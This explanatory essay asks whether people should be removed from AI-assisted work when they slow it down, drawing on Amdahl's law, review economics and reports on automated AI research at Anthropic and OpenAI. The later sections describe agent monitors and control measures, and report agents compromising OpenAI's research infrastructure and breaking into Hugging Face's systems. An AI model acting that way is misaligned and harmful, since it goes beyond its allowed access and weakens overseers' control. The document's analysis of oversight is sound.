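# Whether to remove humans from AI work when they become the bottleneck

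## The dispute and the arithmetic of bottlenecks

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task of many steps without a prompt for each one. Agents now write software, analyse data and run experiments faster than people can specify the work, follow its progress or check the results, so in many organisations the slowest part of the work is a person. Some want to remove people from the process. Others think people look slow because chat windows and progress logs limit how much a person and a model can communicate, and they want to fix that first. The question comes up in medicine, consulting and customer service as well as in programming, and part of it is arithmetic that is more than fifty years old.

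### One task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop can refund only whole orders and wants to refund single items. A developer first writes a specification, a statement of what the finished work must do, including whether the shop returns the shipping fee, what happens to a discount on the whole order, and which account the money comes from. Then the developer or an agent writes the code. The result becomes a pull request, a set of code changes that needs approval before it joins the shared code. Automatic checks, which are tests or comparisons that need no person to judge the result, usually run first. Then, in code review, a colleague who did not write the change reads it and approves it or sends it back.

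When people wrote all the code, the reviewer mostly waited for the developer. As Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. When an agent writes the refund code, it is ready before lunch and then waits for a reviewer who is in a meeting, and later perhaps for a product manager's sign-off. Atlassian, which sells software for planning team work, illustrates the problem with an imagined engineer who finishes code for three features in one day but ships none of them because her reviewer still has yesterday's code to review.

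A less visible wait comes at the start, because the agent cannot begin until somebody has decided about the shipping fee. It may also have to stop halfway when it meets a case that the specification left open. Each of these points has a human in the loop, a person whose input or approval the work needs before it can continue. The bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process.

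The developer can work with the agent in two ways. Under delegation, she hands over the whole task and sees only the result. Under collaboration, she and the agent work on the task together and correct each other as they go. She stops the agent when she notices that its code would refund gift cards in cash, and the agent points out that two of her rules contradict each other. How well collaboration works depends on interaction bandwidth, the amount of intent, knowledge and feedback that can pass between a person and a model in a given time. A typed paragraph carries little of this, partly because people leave out things they know. She may know that the accountants close their books on the 25th but not think to write it down, though she would mention it at once if she saw a refund dated the 26th.

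Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, a catalogue of working patterns for experts, recommends delegating tasks that are self-contained and well understood. People who delegate lose oversight of how the output was produced, and Weiss advises them to regain some of it by reviewing at least a sample.

### Remove people, repair the interface, or choose the cases

The argument for removing people is that agents lose time waiting for them. An agent can try a hundred variants of a program overnight if nobody has to approve each one, but if it needs approval from a person who answers twice a day, it can take only two steps a day. Where an automatic check can judge the result, a person in the loop may add little but delay. Advocates still want people to choose the goal and write the check, but to step out of the loop after that. The researcher Andrej Karpathy gives this advice for areas with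 objective metrics, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

Those who would improve the interface argue that it causes much of what looks like human slowness. People seldom know all their requirements at the start. *Software as Content* (2026), a paper on interfaces for agents, treats preferences as developing through the interaction, and describes the usual chat window as a serial text channel between person and agent. On this view, people lose time typing out what they could have pointed at, and working out afterwards what an agent did for an hour out of sight. Removing the person ends the delay but also loses knowledge that the model never received. *Interaction Models*, an announcement of models for live conversation by the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same argument, saying that people drop out of work that still needs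 them because the interface gives them no way to take part.

A middle position is escalation, which means sending selected cases to a person while the rest proceed automatically. A change to the colour of the refund button could go live by itself, while a change to the amount of the refund could go to a reviewer. OpenAI's early agent Operator worked a little like this. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes how it handed control back to the user for login credentials and payment details. Escalation depends on sorting the cases correctly, because people will spend their time on the wrong ones if the dangerous cases look just like the harmless ones.

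### Amdahl's law

How much can a faster agent do for the whole task? The usual answer comes from computer design and goes back to Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, a three-page conference paper. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In an invented example, the refund feature takes 10 hours, with 2 spent on specifying, 6 on writing and 2 on review. Only the writing speeds up, so p is 0.6. An agent that writes ten times faster cuts the writing to 0.6 hours and the total to 4.6, a speedup of about 2.2. With infinitely fast writing, the total would still be 4 hours and the speedup 2.5. Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain at one step that shows up in finished output. It is low here, at roughly an eighth, because writing speed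 rises by 900% but finished features per hour rise by only about 117%.

Most of the remaining time is human time, so further gains have to come from there. Keeping the tenfold speedup in writing and dropping review cuts the task to 2.6 hours, a speedup of 3.8. Keeping review but halving the time for both human steps with a better interface gives the same result. A manager can abolish review tomorrow, but somebody still has to build the interface.

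The result depends heavily on p. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on AI in chip design, Wang (2026) considers a case in which generating the design takes only a fifth of the total time. Making that step twenty times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.235, and no acceleration of that step could yield more than 1.25. Wang uses the one-fifth figure as an illustration, not as a claim about real projects. If agents also speed up debugging or checking, p increases and so does the maximum speedup.

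Real work also departs from the formula because its steps overlap, so elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If the only review slot is on Thursday, finishing the code on Monday instead of Wednesday doesn't get it reviewed any sooner. Amdahl's figure is also an upper limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports speedups significantly below it in experiments with teams of AI models, even on tasks that split cleanly into independent parts.

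The formula applies to one task, but a team has many. Before the agent came, the developer in the example spent 8 hours on a feature that took 2 hours to review, so one reviewer could serve four developers. If she now writes specifications all day while agents code in the background, she produces four features in 8 hours, and they take 8 hours to review. Four such developers give their one reviewer 32 hours of work a day. According to Wang, the queue keeps growing unless the rate at which candidates arrive, times the share that goes on to the time-consuming check, times the average length of that check, stays below the checkers' capacity. Without hiring more reviewers, a team can filter candidates with a quick check or slow down the agents that produce them, though Wang warns against letting the quick check quietly replace a mandatory final one.

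A standard reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's law, the idea that people with faster tools take on bigger jobs. If the human steps stay at 4 hours and an agent writes code ten times as fast as a person for the other 6, a 10-hour day yields what used to take 64 hours. But this holds only if ten times as much code needs no more specifying or review. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, instead divides human effort into specifying, verifying, correcting and breaking the task into pieces, and assumes that each part grows in proportion to the number of decisions in the task. In this model, a better agent lowers the effort per decision, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the effort.

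The proportionality is an assumption, and Liang acknowledges where it would fail. A good automatic check can nearly eliminate human verification, and an agent that learned during the task would need less and less instruction. But the check does not help much with specification, because people can know that a result is wrong without knowing what the right one would be. Human specification seems likely to remain necessary for a feature like the refund, where each new case (gift cards, discounts, foreign currencies) requires its own decision.

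### What the saved hours leave out

The tie at 3.8 arises because the count stops when the code goes live. Some changes contain defects, and review catches part of them. It is worth keeping when

defect rate × share caught × cost of an escaped defect > cost of the review

Suppose a defect in the refund code takes 100 more hours to fix after release than before, because someone has to trace wrong payments, write to customers and correct the accounts. If 5% of changes contain a defect and review catches 60% of those, a review takes 2 hours and saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 hours on average. At a defect rate of 2%, it saves 1.2 hours, which is less than it takes. The break-even defect rate is about 3.3%.

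Adding the expected loss from escaped defects to the hours of work breaks the tie. All figures in the table are for the invented example, with writing ten times faster.

| Way of working | Hours of work | Total with losses, 5% defects | Total with losses, 2% defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both human steps as they are | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Drop review | 2.6 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Halve both human steps | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

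The bottom row looks best in both columns, but it depends on the generous assumption that a better interface costs nothing and lets a reviewer catch the same 60% in half the time. At a 2% defect rate, the interface has to save at least a fifth of the human time to beat dropping review. At 5%, even review with the existing interface does better than no review.

The inputs are hard to obtain. A team learns its defect rate late, from complaints, and learns the share of defects caught only if someone plants defects on purpose. Averages can also mislead where a rare failure is ruinous. Osmani mentions that team members used to learn how their system fits together by reading each other's changes, a benefit the rule leaves out.

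Whether the shop keeps the review also depends on who bears the 100 hours. If 60 of them fall on customers and their banks, the review takes 2 hours and saves the shop only 1.2, so the shop drops it even though it is worthwhile for everyone combined. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes this mechanism for a whole economy. More computing power lowers the cost of automating, but the cost of verifying falls more slowly because verification takes human time. Deploying unverified work therefore becomes privately rational, while others bear part of the risk. The model is theoretical, but the same incentive already appears in the refund example.

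The middle position is attractive because the rule applies to each kind of case separately. Suppose the average defect rate is 2%, but a warning sign marks a fifth of the changes, and these have a rate of 8% while the others have 0.5%. Per hundred changes, reviewing everything takes 200 hours and saves 120. Reviewing only the marked twenty takes 40 hours and saves 96. Using the warning sign turns a net loss of 80 hours into a net gain of 56, with no change in the reviewers' skill.

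Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried such sorting on medical audits. An agent searched a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. Above a threshold the answer stood; below it the case went to a clinician. The reliability of the combined system is then

c × a + (1 − c) × h

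where c is the share of cases that the system accepts automatically, a the success rate among those, and h the success rate of the human reviewers on the rest. The researchers picked the cheapest threshold that met their target on one set of cases, froze it, and tested it on cases they had held back.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of them and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, which is effectively a tie. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Clinicians would therefore have to review 96 more cases per thousand with GPT-5.4. Two equally accurate agents can differ in how well their stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and better separation reduces the need for human review. The calculation assumed a success rate for the reviewers, so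 the percentages could shift with real clinicians. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also propose reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system still qualifies, which a hospital could compare with the success rate of its own staff.

### Speed, judgment and the channel

"Humans are the bottleneck" can mean several different things, and they call for different remedies.

People may be too slow at reading and deciding. Osmani remarks that an agent produces a thousand lines of code in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and human reading speed has not changed. If speed is the limit, sound work sits in a queue, the reviewer approves it almost unaltered once she gets to it, and a second reviewer of the same skill shortens the wait without changing the verdicts. The wait is easy to measure from timestamps on pull requests. More reviewers, automatic checks or fewer reviews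 would all help. Osmani uses coding agents to sort incoming pull requests.

A second possibility is poor judgment. The reviewer has enough time and understands the change, but still approves a bad one or rejects a good one. One can test for this by planting known defects and counting how many she catches when she is in no hurry, or by comparing her final decisions with what the agent would have done alone. If her corrections make the results worse on average, more time and a better screen won't help. Keeping people in the loop assumes that they decide better than the AI, and Axios notes that this isn't always true. Training or a different reviewer might help. If neither does, poor judgment is the best argument for removing the person from that particular decision.

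The third limit is a narrow channel between the person and the model. The person knows the right answer and could give it quickly, but it doesn't reach the model in time, or the model's work doesn't reach her in a form she can take in. For example, the developer reads the finished refund code and says at once that the accountants will never accept it. The sign of this limit is rework that traces back to facts somebody already knew. A cleaner test is to give the same person the same amount of time but a different way of working, such as a view of the agent's plan and a chance to interrupt, and see whether the results improve. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of agents, lists what users need here: to set bounds on an agent's autonomy, inspect its progress, step in at the right moment and recover from failures. An ambiguous request that would get one bad answer from a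 chatbot can send an agent through a long run of steps, some of them irreversible, before the user sees the misunderstanding.

Even a wider channel is limited by what people can express. Weiss draws on the idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and cannot fully put into words, and regards judgment as the hardest part to pass on. People may express some of this knowledge only when they see a concrete result and object to it. That is a reason to show them intermediate results, and to doubt that any interface will let them state everything at the beginning and leave the rest to the AI.

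In practice the three limits are hard to tell apart. As his queue grows, Atlassian's imagined reviewer starts to skim, and his misses then look like bad judgment although the cause is lack of time. A reviewer who has to reconstruct an agent's reasoning from a bare list of changes looks slow, although she spends most of her time making up for a poor channel. It therefore makes sense to vary one thing at a time, first giving the reviewer ample time, then changing what she can see and say, and attributing the remaining errors to judgment. An organisation that skips this and removes the reviewer will work faster whichever limit it had, so the faster throughput alone is very little evidence of which one it was.

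### Total effort per accepted result

Agents make it easy to produce more output, so volume is no longer a good measure of productivity. Suppose one team produces 30 changes in a week, of which 12 pass review, and its people spend 96 hours specifying, supervising, reviewing and repairing the work. A second team produces 15 changes, of which 12 also pass, and its people spend 60 hours. The first team is twice as productive by volume, but it spends 8 hours of human effort per accepted change, while the second spends 5. The first team's 96 hours include the time spent reviewing the 18 changes that failed.

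Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ask for this kind of accounting in *Work Agents*, a survey of the field. The effort of delegation includes specifying the task, supervising the agent, correcting its work and fitting the result into whatever comes next. Computing costs should be counted too, because an agent can save a person an hour by running up a large bill. The survey cites a comparison in which the same model achieved similar success rates at substantially different cost, depending on the harness (the software that supplies the model with context and runs its tools). Human hours and computing can be priced and added into one figure, but it is wise to report them separately too, since reviewers are often scarce even when there is enough money.

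The effort per accepted result depends on how strict the review is, and a reviewer can lower it by approving everything. Wang proposes measuring the time from a request to an accepted change, but says other figures must be reported with it, including the acceptance rate, human effort, computing cost and the defects still found by a protected later test. Two ways of working cannot be ranked on time alone if they accept different levels of assurance. For the refund feature, this means adding the expected loss from escaped defects to the hours of work, as in the table above.

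Even accepted work may achieve little. Xu and colleagues mention a natural experiment on the petition site Change.org, where the language of petitions changed after AI writing assistance became available but outcomes did not improve. The measure also treats every human hour only as effort to be reduced, which is too simple when people benefit from the work. *Software as Content* argues that taking part in a decision builds understanding and preserves the ability to change course. Catalini and colleagues make a similar point about junior staff, who become competent reviewers by doing the routine work that agents now take over. A firm that cuts those hours will lower its effort per accepted result this year, but in ten years it may have nobody left who can judge the results.

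## AI research with fewer people in the loop

Some research on AI models, unlike the refund feature, can be judged by a single number, so one person can leave an agent to run experiments all night without approving any of them. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that does this. AI companies are now trying something similar with whole research departments, where the numbers are much harder to trust.

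### Karpathy's overnight loop

In Autoresearch, an AI agent looks for better ways to train a small language model on a single graphics processor. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the project, describes its three main files. Nobody edits the first, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation tools. The agent edits the second, a training script of about 630 lines with the model, the optimiser and the training loop. A person writes the third, a page of plain-language instructions on what to try and how to proceed.

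The agent reads the instructions, changes something in the training script and trains the model for about five minutes. It then scores the result. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

The score is called validation bits per byte:

bits per byte = total bits needed to encode the held-back text / number of bytes in that text

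The model did not see the held-back text in training. The better it predicts this text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it, so a lower score is better. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the agent could easily lower an average per token by using shorter tokens, which are easier to predict. Dividing by bytes keeps the scores comparable when the agent changes the size of the vocabulary. According to the blog techntrek (2026), the agent also cannot install new packages or change the evaluation, so it cannot improve its score by rewriting the test.

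An early chart of the project's results, reproduced by Garry's List, shows 83 experiments with 15 changes kept. Most were small adjustments, such as halving the amount of text the model processes before each update. Karpathy then left the agent working for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The software vendor Verdent reports that these changes cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

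About 97% of the experiments in that run produced no improvement, and Karpathy would have needed almost 12 hours to approve all the experiments at one minute each. His advice to step out of the loop where the metric is objective is sound here, because a person reviewing a proposed change to the learning rate can only guess what a five-minute run will show.

Even with an objective metric, a person needs to watch for two problems. The first is that with 700 attempts against one score, some changes will improve it by luck. Testing the successful changes on a larger model, which the agent had not been tuning, was a sensible check, and they passed. The second is that the loop favours changes that help within five minutes. Halving the amount of text per update lets the model make more updates in that time, but the agent would discard a change that helps only in a month-long run. A person still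 has to check whether the score measures what they want.

### A safety problem with a score

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives every new model a test much like autoresearch. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, shows the average speedup rising from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, as Anthropic points out, so the comparison with the human is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

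A second experiment gave the agents much more freedom. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and designed every experiment themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

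share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a score of 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working an ordinary week would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and nobody knows how much they would have recovered in ten weeks. But the agents ran in parallel and cost less per hour than most researchers' salaries, so the comparison is still reasonably fair for an employer.

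However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over to a larger model, but that model was still fairly small and the goal was the same. Here the score was a proxy for a broader goal, a supervision method that works on the models people use, and scoring 97% did not produce one. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic concludes that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played", but that role was large, because framing the problem as a gap with a measurable floor and ceiling had already turned an open question into something close to an autoresearch task.

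### Who picks the better next step

Most day-to-day research has no such score. When a training run keeps crashing or a model does badly on a benchmark, the researcher must decide what to look at next. Anthropic thinks people's remaining advantage lies in this judgment, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It also tried to measure how long the advantage might last.

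The company reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations. It picked 129 moments where the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models then saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

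Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% figure because the human had gone wrong, and anyone who suggests something different at such a moment has a good chance of beating the choice actually made. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the models have better judgment than people. To account for this, the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

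The second set is a check on the judge, because a judge that simply favoured Claude's proposals would have favoured them in both sets. The first set is useful for comparing models, since all of them faced the same 129 situations, and the newer model does better there. With so few situations, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

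Neither figure says how often a model would beat a researcher over a whole working day. That depends on how often researchers go astray, which Anthropic did not measure. If q is the share of moments when they do, and the two sets are typical of bad and good moments, then

model's overall win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

The model would win more than half the time only if researchers went astray at more than 68% of moments. If they go astray at one moment in five, the model wins about 29% of the time. The calculation is rough because many real choices are neither clearly bad nor clearly good, and because the 20% win rate used for moments when researchers are on track covers several models.

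Anthropic's test shows why replacing a researcher differs from advising her. If she made 100 decisions, 20 of them bad, a model that replaced her would improve on about 13 of the bad ones and 16 of the good ones. In the other 71 cases, its choice would be no better than hers and often worse. A researcher who saw both options and always recognised the better one would get the 29 improvements without any of the worse choices. Real researchers would not always recognise it, and the test had no condition in which they chose between the two options. Such a condition would bear most directly on whether to remove people or give them a better way to work with the model.

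Anthropic argues, against those who expect judgment to remain human, that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at most of that. Even if models never learn to choose problems well, it argues, each person would steer much more work. The company also thinks models may acquire "research taste", as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence for this, but it comes from short-range decisions within a project that a person had already chosen.

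### The queue moves to review

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's earlier post *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* counted pull requests instead and found that engineers merged 67% more per day as they adopted the company's coding agent.

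Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law. A bottleneck also formed outside engineering, where staff working with capable models produced many more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company could pursue. More reviewers would not help there, because the company has to decide what is worth doing.

Anthropic added an automated code reviewer, a Claude model that now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer against past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

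Catching a third of these bugs is more impressive than it may sound, because all of them had got past the engineers who wrote the code and any checks in use at the time. Past incidents serve the same purpose as planted defects, with the advantage that the bugs are real. Still, the other two thirds would have reached users. The figure also covers only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs people catch would get past the automated reviewer, which a manager needs to know before dropping human review. Nor does it include false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. On this evidence, the automated reviewer is worth using alongside people, but justifying its use in their place would require a different test.

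Having one model family both write and review most of the code is also a problem because two copies of Claude may well miss the same things. Two people who trained in different places are less likely to. A test on bugs from a period when people wrote more of the code can't measure how often both copies would miss the same bug.

### What "Claude leads 26%" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The finding that drew the most attention was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

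Anthropic's figures for Claude's role in its internal AI research and development use a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, through levels where AI assists, collaborates and then leads, to AL5, full autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that at AL4 the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached full autonomy.

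Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks sampled from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, including 378 in the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind, and a separate Claude instance assigned each one a level.

Claude therefore rated how much of the work Claude does. A second model guards against careless mistakes by the first, but both will place a task too high if they treat a confident progress message in Slack as proof that an agent did the work. The same doubt applies to several of the company's other measures, including the next-step test and the success rate for coding sessions, which a Claude judge also scored. The jump from under 1% to 26% is too large for a small bias to explain, and the direction is probably right, but the exact level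 is less certain.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic worries about the step from "collaborates" to "leads". An AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research, and people may then fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are.

People are already spread thin in overseeing AI research. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. One automatic monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. That month it blocked more than 20,000 actions, about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made. Another monitor reads what agents have already done and flags about 100,000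 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

Nobody could manage escalation on this scale without automatic sorting. Fifty transcripts a week is ten per working day, which a small team can read with care, but it is only one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Whether that is enough depends on the ranking that picks the fifty. If one flagged transcript in a thousand contained something serious, there would be 100 such transcripts a week, and people would see at most half of them even if the ranking were perfect. To find out how good the ranking is, the company would also have to send reviewers a random sample of the other 99,950.

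### Agent hours and research progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in the same month as Anthropic's figures, reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the people worked.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures how long agents run, not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. It therefore doesn't show that research is going three or four times as fast. If four agents work on the same bug and three of them fail, the figure counts the time of all four. If a new agent finishes the same job in half the time, the figure goes down.

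OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that agents handle worst will take up more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power also limits progress. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

People set the research priorities at OpenAI, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. People also help with individual tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary because the agent might have recovered by itself. Still, a company that removed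 people from these tasks in the summer of 2026 would have risked losing a good part of its successes.

The company's next report, in November, showed the same unevenness. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI still described people as central. Computing was also expensive. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of it a day at list prices, and by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000. Measuring effort per accepted result without this cost would greatly overstate the agents' efficiency.

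Even specialists disagree about how much of the extra effort turns into progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considered what the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of progress still needs as much other work as before. Then, by Amdahl's law, even instant coding could at most double output. Code has risen eightfold, so on these assumptions most of the extra code is not producing proportionate progress. Engineers may be testing many more ideas in code and finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this model.

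Staff surveys lead to a similar dispute. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that overall progress would not double until AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both numbers. Redwood guesses that progress would double once everyone worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies roughly forty times.

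The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining data and interviewing people at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

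Code output per engineer has risen eightfold while the pace of progress has doubled, and AI did not cause all of that doubling. Roughly a tenth of the increase in code therefore shows up as faster progress due to AI. This estimate is crude, since lines of code overstate the work done and the two figures cover different periods, but a tenth of a very large increase is still a lot. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, which doesn't fit well with the idea that human review is holding everything up. Review may slow the company down without being close to a hard limit, especially while the company keeps automating parts of it.

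Outsiders cannot examine this closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had complained in *When AI Builds AI* that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that would also track whether oversight keeps pace, since capability benchmarks show little about that.

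### Fewer favours between colleagues

These figures leave out some of what people lose. One Anthropic employee described work as a "gift economy of small favors", in which asking a colleague for help with a script created a little debt and a little mutual awareness. The employee wrote that Claude is faster and creates no debt, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Another employee feels on good days that everything is automated and "nothing I do matters". On bad days everything breaks, and the employee realises they have no idea what they have been doing. The second complaint is more serious for the company, because someone who has lost track of their own project can't correct the agent's misunderstandings, and the company relies on that same person to judge the result. Experts can lose track of a project even when their skills are intact, so this problem differs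 from the gradual loss of skill that worries teachers.

Anthropic selected these two accounts from internal discussions, so they can't be used to judge how common the feelings are. OpenAI's data suggest that at least the change in behaviour is widespread. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not take their questions to another channel staffed by people.

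OpenAI says this eases a bottleneck, and it surely does for a researcher with a crashed experiment. It also gave the team that answered the questions some of its time back. But that team used to hear every week what was going wrong across the organisation, and the people asking learned who knew about what. Neither company has tried to measure whether staff now duplicate more work or notice shared problems later. It would not be hard to compare teams that kept their office hours with teams that dropped them.

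A better interface to the agent would not restore the conversations that people no longer have with each other. An organisation could deliberately keep some of them, for instance by having colleagues present their agents' work to one another each week, though that time would appear as waste in its productivity figures.

### Keeping the ability to stop

Apart from productivity, both companies want people involved because a flaw in a model that helps build its successor may pass into the successor and into the tools people would use to find the flaw. A defect in the refund code, by contrast, costs a shop money only until somebody fixes it. In its June report, Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models becomes more frequent and less understood with every generation, until people lose control. It adds that people might be unable to tell whether this was happening.

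The rule for deciding when a review is worthwhile doesn't work here, because nobody can sensibly estimate the harm from losing control of the models that do the research. Autoresearch avoids the problem by keeping the evaluation in a file that the agent isn't allowed to edit. A company whose agents write most of its code, including code for tests and monitoring, has to deliberately keep the evaluation separate from the agents. One way is to have people who can overrule them.

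OpenAI had to use that power in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed an incident in which, according to Сизов, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the startup Hugging Face.

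The episode shows that people at the company could still stop a process that was already running. Later events suggest, however, that stopping one model does not necessarily slow the company's work overall. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the share of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Total processor use in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

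OpenAI says that it does not know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

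A company that keeps people in the loop for this reason works more slowly, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that one company stopping alone would mainly change who is in front. An agreement would need several laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, even though a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

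## Software that no human writes or reviews

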